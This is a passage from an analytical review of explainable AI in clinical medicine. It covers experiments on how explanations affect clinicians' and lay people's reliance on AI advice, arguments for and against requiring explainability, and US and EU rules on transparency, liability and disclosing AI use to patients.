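Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half made a diagnosis before seeing it, and the other half saw it first, then reconsidered each case with the advice hidden. By the end, both groups had seen the same information, and their accuracy was nearly the same, both among lay people and among doctors.

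The order may still have affected how people reached their answers. When the advice came first, the share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, although this was not statistically significant. Among doctors who read written paragraphs, the deferential share was 19.0 points higher. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the doctors' resistance to bad advice. However, the 153 doctors were split into eight groups of about 19, so a gap of 19 points is only three or four people.

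Other research seems to favour early advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both findings would follow if early advice has more influence, for better or worse. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, which protects their independent judgement and makes any disagreement visible. If the model is right much more often than the doctor, committing first could also lead doctors to reject more correct advice.

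If clinicians recorded their diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, software could also save explanations for when the two differ. One of the HIV clinicians Wu and colleagues interviewed said they would open explanations when they disagreed with the model. The software could then show similar cases or conflicting findings. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar design, but they did not test it.

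### Trust and accuracy

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They counted how many studies that measured each outcome directly found an improvement:

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
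| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. The second row, which looks better, includes studies that compared explained AI with no AI. In one study the reviewers list as positive, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRIs were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions and 88.5% accurate with heat maps as well. The heat maps made no significant difference, so the improvement came from the predictions.

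Only six studies directly measured whether explanations help clinicians resist wrong advice, and the results were mixed. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The two studies with good results used explanations designed to prevent easy agreement, for example by presenting contrasting arguments. The evidence as a whole is weak. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than 10 clinicians.

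More detailed explanations do not necessarily help clinicians. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, which the reviewers count among the more reliable studies, adding detail made explanations harder to understand, lowered diagnostic accuracy and had no effect on trust. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood a model's output.

Trust may also depend little on evidence that a model works. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI systems in 16 written scenarios. Whether the system could explain its output affected their ratings about six times as much as its stated accuracy did (coefficients of 0.63 and 0.10). A familiar interface and agreement among colleagues mattered about as much as an explanation. The size of such effects depends on how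 much the stated accuracy differs between scenarios, and people may act differently with real patients.

People who worked with actual explanations reacted less uniformly. The earlier study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists' trust and confidence rose significantly when an AI gave the kind of reasons they use themselves. Nicolson and colleagues' sonographers became slightly more confident in their estimates, but their trust in the model did not rise. By the end of the study they were less comfortable with using such models in their own practice, and their average agreement fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some sonographers lost trust because the model's explanations did not match how sonographers judge age by eye. If so, trust in both studies depended on the plausibility of the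 explanations, and a faithful explanation of an accurate but unfamiliar method could reduce trust.

### What patients prefer

There is less research on patients. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with what-if explanations. Similarly, in an experiment included in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 118 people, mostly non-experts, preferred what-if images to two kinds of heat map.

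The preference is easy to understand, because a what-if explanation describes a concrete change. But patients could mistake it for medical advice, and measuring their satisfaction would not reveal that. Researchers could test for this better by asking patients afterwards what they thought the result meant and what they planned to do.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), a review, recommends telling patients in plain language what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. It also recommends that patients be able to distinguish the algorithm's estimate from their doctor's recommendation. For people using AI at home, Xu and colleagues suggest showing similar images instead of a persuasive written argument, because comparing images takes active effort. Their results only partly support this, since similar images did less harm than written paragraphs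 when the AI was wrong but did more harm than the prediction alone.

### Why the results conflict

Written explanations helped lay people most on average, helped primary care doctors least and may have helped radiologists. Expertise is one reason for these differences, but the tasks also differed. A lay person choosing between two answers can adopt the AI's, whereas the primary care doctors had to name diseases themselves and could list the AI's answer second.

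The explanations also came from different sources. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before giving its own diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a separate image network made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it. GPT-4V had no access to the network's internal workings, so its paragraphs could make a wrong prediction sound sensible but could not reveal why the network had made it.

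The AI's accuracy matters too. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues. In that experiment, an AI that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap between primary care doctors' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it. An explanation that encourages people to follow the AI would probably increase the benefit of the more accurate AI and the harm from the less accurate one.

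Several of these experiments used older AI. GPT-4 and GPT-4V date from 2023, the same year that Gaube and colleagues' participants read the scans. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so ignoring them does more harm, but they also write more fluently, which could make their remaining mistakes harder to spot. The figures of 13.4 and −21.1 points therefore measure lay people's reactions to one older system and may not apply to a current chatbot.

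### Trials in live care

Ud Din and colleagues found one study that tested explanations in real time in a working hospital. In it, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. They may have ignored the AI or already agreed with it. Either way, gains in a reader study may not carry over to a busy department, because participants in an experiment can concentrate on one image at a time and know they are being tested.

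None of the experiments described here measured what happened to patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for prospective studies that compare a prediction alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. Researchers would also record every time a clinician overrode the AI. Analysing right and wrong predictions separately would show whether the explanations reduced over-reliance, under-reliance or neither.

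Such a trial would have to be large. If explanations raised the share of correct diagnoses from 79.9% to 82.7%, the same increase as in the dermatologists' accuracy, a trial would need about 3,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each doctor treated many of the patients, and still more to detect an effect on deaths or complications, because many diagnostic errors do no lasting harm.

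Hospitals would also have to decide what staff should do when they believe the AI is wrong. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Dutch clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for responding to uncertainty or errors. If a doctor spots a mistake but has nobody to report it to, they can still protect that patient, but the AI may make the same mistake with others.

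## Whether medical AI must be explainable

Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice, yet many people still want to make them compulsory. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. People disagree partly about what to ask for. Some want to know why a model gave one patient a particular result, while others want information about the system, such as which patients' data it was trained on and how often it is wrong. A developer can publish a network's error rates without being able to explain any of its outputs.

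### The comparison with drugs

The best-known case against a requirement comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who published it in 2019. It has three premises:

1. Doctors already use treatments without knowing why they work.
2. Careful testing is a better guide to what works than theories about mechanisms, which are often wrong.
3. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain causes avoidable illness and death.

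London concludes that accuracy is often enough once researchers have established it.

Medical history supports the first premise. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sailors who ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy when nobody knew why it worked. Papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review add the examples of paracetamol, metformin and gastric bypass surgery.

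Carissa Véliz and colleagues, quoted by Pierce and colleagues, reply that aspirin's mechanism is constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. This is a good objection to a network that its developer keeps retraining. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) describes a legal scholar's scenario in which a network for eye disease improves overall with each update but gets worse at detecting one variant, and then misdiagnoses a patient who has it. But a developer can freeze the weights, or test every new version on each variant before releasing it, and neither precaution requires explaining individual outputs.

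Drugs are also better characterised than networks in ways unrelated to mechanism. A manufacturer measures how quickly the body clears a drug, how its effect changes with the dose and which other drugs interfere with it. A doctor can therefore predict roughly what half a dose will do. Doctors have no similar rule for a network, whose output may flip after an invisible change to the image. Developers could narrow this gap by publishing experiments in which they vary the scanner, the exposure or a marker on the film.

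Another reply in the review is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors went into the decision, and can hold back if the trials included few patients like the one being treated. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same comparison with a network's training data. That works only if the developer describes the patients in that data.

### What testing can establish

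Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed the second premise in 2021. They argue that a doctor needs reliable knowledge that a treatment is likely to help, and that a reliable process can supply this knowledge even if nobody can follow its steps. They also think that adding a program to explain an opaque model only moves the problem, because someone then has to trust the second program. But they don't give up on explanation altogether, because they believe AI would then lose much of the trust it needs.

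Critics reply that a network may be less reliable in new settings. One paper in the review mentions a network for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. In a Thai hospital, it could not grade many photographs because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen regard this as a problem with the algorithm and its data, which open development practices would reveal. They seem to be right, since explaining each output would not have improved the lighting.

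A harder problem for London is that a model can predict accurately and still give harmful advice, as the pneumonia models would have done for people with asthma. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to use such a model and counted deaths could have exposed the error without anyone inspecting the model. Drugs usually have to pass such trials. The experiments on explained AI measured clinicians' answers, not patient outcomes, so the comparison with drugs applies only to AI systems tested as thoroughly as a drug.

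Those who want to require explanations also argue that average reliability does not tell a doctor whether a particular patient's result is wrong. Suppose a network is right for 98% of 900 ordinary patients and 70% of 100 patients with an unusual anatomy. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%, which would badly mislead anyone in the smaller group. Publishing separate figures for the two groups would fix this, but 30 patients in the smaller group would still get a wrong result, and doctors could not identify them from the figures.

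An explanation helps here only if wrong results tend to come with visibly worse explanations. Sometimes they do, as when a heat map highlights a marker in the corner of the film, but often the map highlights a plausible area whether the result is right or wrong. The premise is true, but it supports requiring an explanation only if that kind of explanation has been shown to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

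In his third premise, London assumes that explainable models are less accurate. Rudin disputes this, with good evidence for tables of clinical measurements and weaker evidence for images. The concept model for ovarian ultrasound, for example, lost four percentage points of accuracy on familiar data. If the difference were the same in practice, requiring the concept model would cause about 40 extra errors per 1,000 patients. Nobody has established whether the named findings would help doctors catch more than 40 errors per 1,000.

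### False reassurance

Two papers from 2021 raised a different objection, that the available explanations may be worse than none. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called them a false hope and recommended thorough validation across diverse populations. Boris Babic and colleagues called them "fool's gold" because they rationalise an output after the fact and give people the illusion of understanding it.

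Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, writes that a clinician reading a heat map has to guess which feature of the highlighted area influenced the network, and will probably assume it was whatever the clinician finds important.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a network does, but argue that people learn from approximations all the time. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the predictions alone. They also note that a human expert's stated reasons often don't match how the expert reached a judgement, yet doctors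 rely on them.

The comparison with human experts has limits, because a doctor who doubts a colleague's reasons can ask about them, and learns over the years when that colleague tends to be wrong. Holm's comparison with the ideal gas law is better. The law is false of every real gas but still explains how gases behave, and physicists can use it safely because they know when it fails, such as at high pressure. Holm accepts that explanations of AI still have to meet that standard. A hospital would need to know for which patients and faults its heat maps mislead, and tests so far suggest that the maps miss many unsuspected faults.

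The objection therefore applies to a rule that accepts any explanation, since a developer could comply by adding a reassuring picture. It isn't a reason to avoid an explanation method in a setting where that method has passed a test.

### What clinicians and patients are owed

Holm's own argument for explanations starts from the clinician's responsibility to justify decisions to the patient. Under the ideal of shared decision-making, the two also weigh the options together. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks the removal of both breasts first among treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but cannot explain why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm thinks this is not enough for such a decision, but accepts that accuracy alone may justify relying on AI for some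 others.

The woman deserves more than a ranking of treatments, but a list of the inputs that most influenced it would not help her much. Suppose the system predicts that 94% of women like her will be alive in ten years after the larger operation and 93% after a smaller one. Many women would accept a survival chance one percentage point lower to have the smaller operation. To make that choice, she needs to know the estimates, how uncertain they are and that the system ranks treatments by survival alone. Her doctor could tell her all of this without knowing how the network computed either figure.

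Blackman and Veerapen compare AI outputs with clinical guidelines and with diagnoses that doctors already give without a full explanation, such as when a disease has no known cause or when they have ruled out everything else. In their view, many arguments for requiring explainability wrongly assume that the doctor will rely on the AI alone.

Pierce and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that accuracy is sufficient justification for today's patient but that medicine needs causal explanations to improve care for future patients. Their one non-negotiable demand is that everyone should know exactly what a system's terms mean. A review they cite found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. One criterion is low urine output over 12 hours, which some developers might define as less than 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight in every hour, and others as less than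 6 ml/kg in total. A patient who passes 0.4 ml/kg in eleven of the hours and 1 ml/kg in the other passes 5.4 ml/kg in total, and so has a kidney injury under only the second definition. A doctor who doesn't know which definition the model uses cannot tell what its alarm means, however accurate the model is.

### American law

American and European rules ask mostly for information about the system:

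| Rule | Explanation of a single decision | Information about the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US test for software outside device regulation | In part | Yes |
| US health-record rule, until 28 December 2026 | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Only details of any ability to provide one | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but the human overseer must be able to interpret outputs | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for certain uses | No |

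The first rule dates from 2016, when Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the four criteria that software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory devices or monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
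3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA's device rules normally apply to it. A network that reads X-rays fails the first criterion whether or not its decisions are explained.

The FDA's final guidance, published in January 2026, mostly recommends providing information about the software as a whole, although the wording of the fourth criterion suggests an explanation of each recommendation. This information covers the software's purpose, intended users and required inputs, along with a plain-language account of how developers built and validated it, including the data and clinical study results. Only one item concerns the individual patient. The output should include relevant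 facts about that patient and anything known or unknown that the professional should consider, which could include a missing test result. A neural network that estimates risk from a patient's record could apparently satisfy this without calculating attribution scores.

Urgency also matters, because people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine. In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. The same software would be a regulated device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device. Under the previous guidance, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion. National Law Review reports that the new version removes most of that language and considers urgency under the fourth criterion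 instead. This makes sense because a nurse with one minute to reach a patient has no time to review the basis for an alarm.

The FDA has also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single answer. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other criteria. A program may therefore turn a radiologist's written findings into a proposed diagnosis, as long as it does not analyse the scan itself.

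The health-record rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Certified products support care in more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Since January 2025, developers who supply predictive tools with this software have had to provide 31 facts about each tool, including who funded it, which data it learned from, how well it performs and how it will be monitored. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule covers any model that derives relationships from example data, so developers must provide the same facts for a risk score derived this way, even one simple enough to read, as for a neural network.

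That requirement is about to end. ONC's new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC had proposed removing 34. One revision drops the requirement for the 31 facts, and developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

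Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the labels were really for the hospital committees that choose and monitor software.

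The commenters have the better argument, because clinicians' habits at the bedside are weak evidence about whether a purchasing committee needs to know who was in the training data. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may have little power to insist. Nonalgorithmic adds that only the discrimination rule remains for the many record tools outside the FDA's device review. That may slightly overstate the loss, because tools that avoid device regulation under the four criteria must still let professionals review the basis of their recommendations. But the criteria don't require anyone to monitor the tool after installation.

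Monitoring an AI system can reveal a lot without explaining its decisions. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Recording both decisions was enough to show that reviewers had approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not (22 of the remaining 38 percentage points).

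### European law

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not require every network to have this ability.

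Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not specify which tools or how faithful they must be.

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives an individual a right to an explanation. Someone who is significantly affected by a decision, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. A device that reads scans is normally high-risk under a different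 part of the Act, so its patients do not have this right. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) treats the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, which is too broad for most diagnostic software.

Even where Article 86 applies, a hospital might comply by saying that software rated a patient as non-urgent because of normal vital signs and that a nurse agreed. It is unclear whether the hospital must also show that the vital signs drove the rating. Ankolekar notes that the law does not define what counts as a meaningful explanation in clinical practice, and suggests judging explanations by whether patients can use them.

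The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients may paradoxically weaken their claim to an explanation. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the software.

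Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Who answers for a mistake

Doctors also have to consider how a court might interpret an explanation. Mansi and Riedl showed ten American physicians a mock-up of a system that recommends drug doses and asked what could go wrong. All ten worried that doctors would rely on it without thinking, which could amount to negligence. Three did not know how AI would affect the ways they limit their legal risk, such as consulting a specialist and recording the conversation. One wondered what would happen in a lawsuit if the record showed that a doctor had rejected the AI's recommendation because it did not match a guideline.

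An explanation could make such a record a greater legal risk for the doctor. If a heat map highlighted the wrong part of a scan and the doctor followed the AI anyway, a patient's lawyer could argue that the warning was on the screen. If the doctor overruled correct advice that came with good reasons, the lawyer could cite those reasons against the doctor. Most of the ten said they would disregard the AI whenever it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. A better explanation of the model may not fix this under-reliance, because the reasons for it are legal.

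Mansi and Riedl recommend telling doctors how the system's records might be used in a legal case, even if that means saying nobody knows yet. The study is small, and doctors often misjudge their legal risk, but mistaken beliefs about liability can change how they treat patients as much as correct ones.

Responsibility need not fall on the doctor alone. In 2019 the American Medical Association objected to holding clinicians fully liable when an autonomous AI makes a diagnosis they would not be comfortable making themselves. Several legal scholars want to divide the risk among doctors, developers and hospitals. Under either approach, a developer would have some reason to supply explanations, even if they were not very faithful, because it could then argue that the doctor had a chance to spot the error.

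### Telling patients that AI took part

Patients have a separate claim to know that AI was involved. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) imagines a patient whose doctor reports that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later, the patient learns that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez writes that current American law does not require anyone to tell the patient about the algorithm.

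Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, which would require doctors to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The legal basis is *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 American case that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already treat the use of a different surgeon, a trainee's involvement or an outside company's reading of a scan as relevant to consent, and Rodriguez argues that the same principle covers AI. Doctors would not have to give a technical explanation, and patients could not veto the AI or insist on a human-only alternative.

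Requiring hospitals to disclose their use of AI avoids the main weakness of compulsory explanations, because a hospital can truthfully say it used AI even if nobody understands the network. Disclosure also gives patients a reason to ask how often the system is wrong for people like them, which is probably more useful to them than a heat map. But it is hard to decide when AI participates meaningfully enough to require disclosure. In many radiology departments, software sorts the scans before a person reads any of them. Moving a scan down the list does not change what the radiologist sees in it, but it could delay the diagnosis of a bleed by an hour. If every such use must be disclosed, patients will get the same notice with every scan and may stop reading it.
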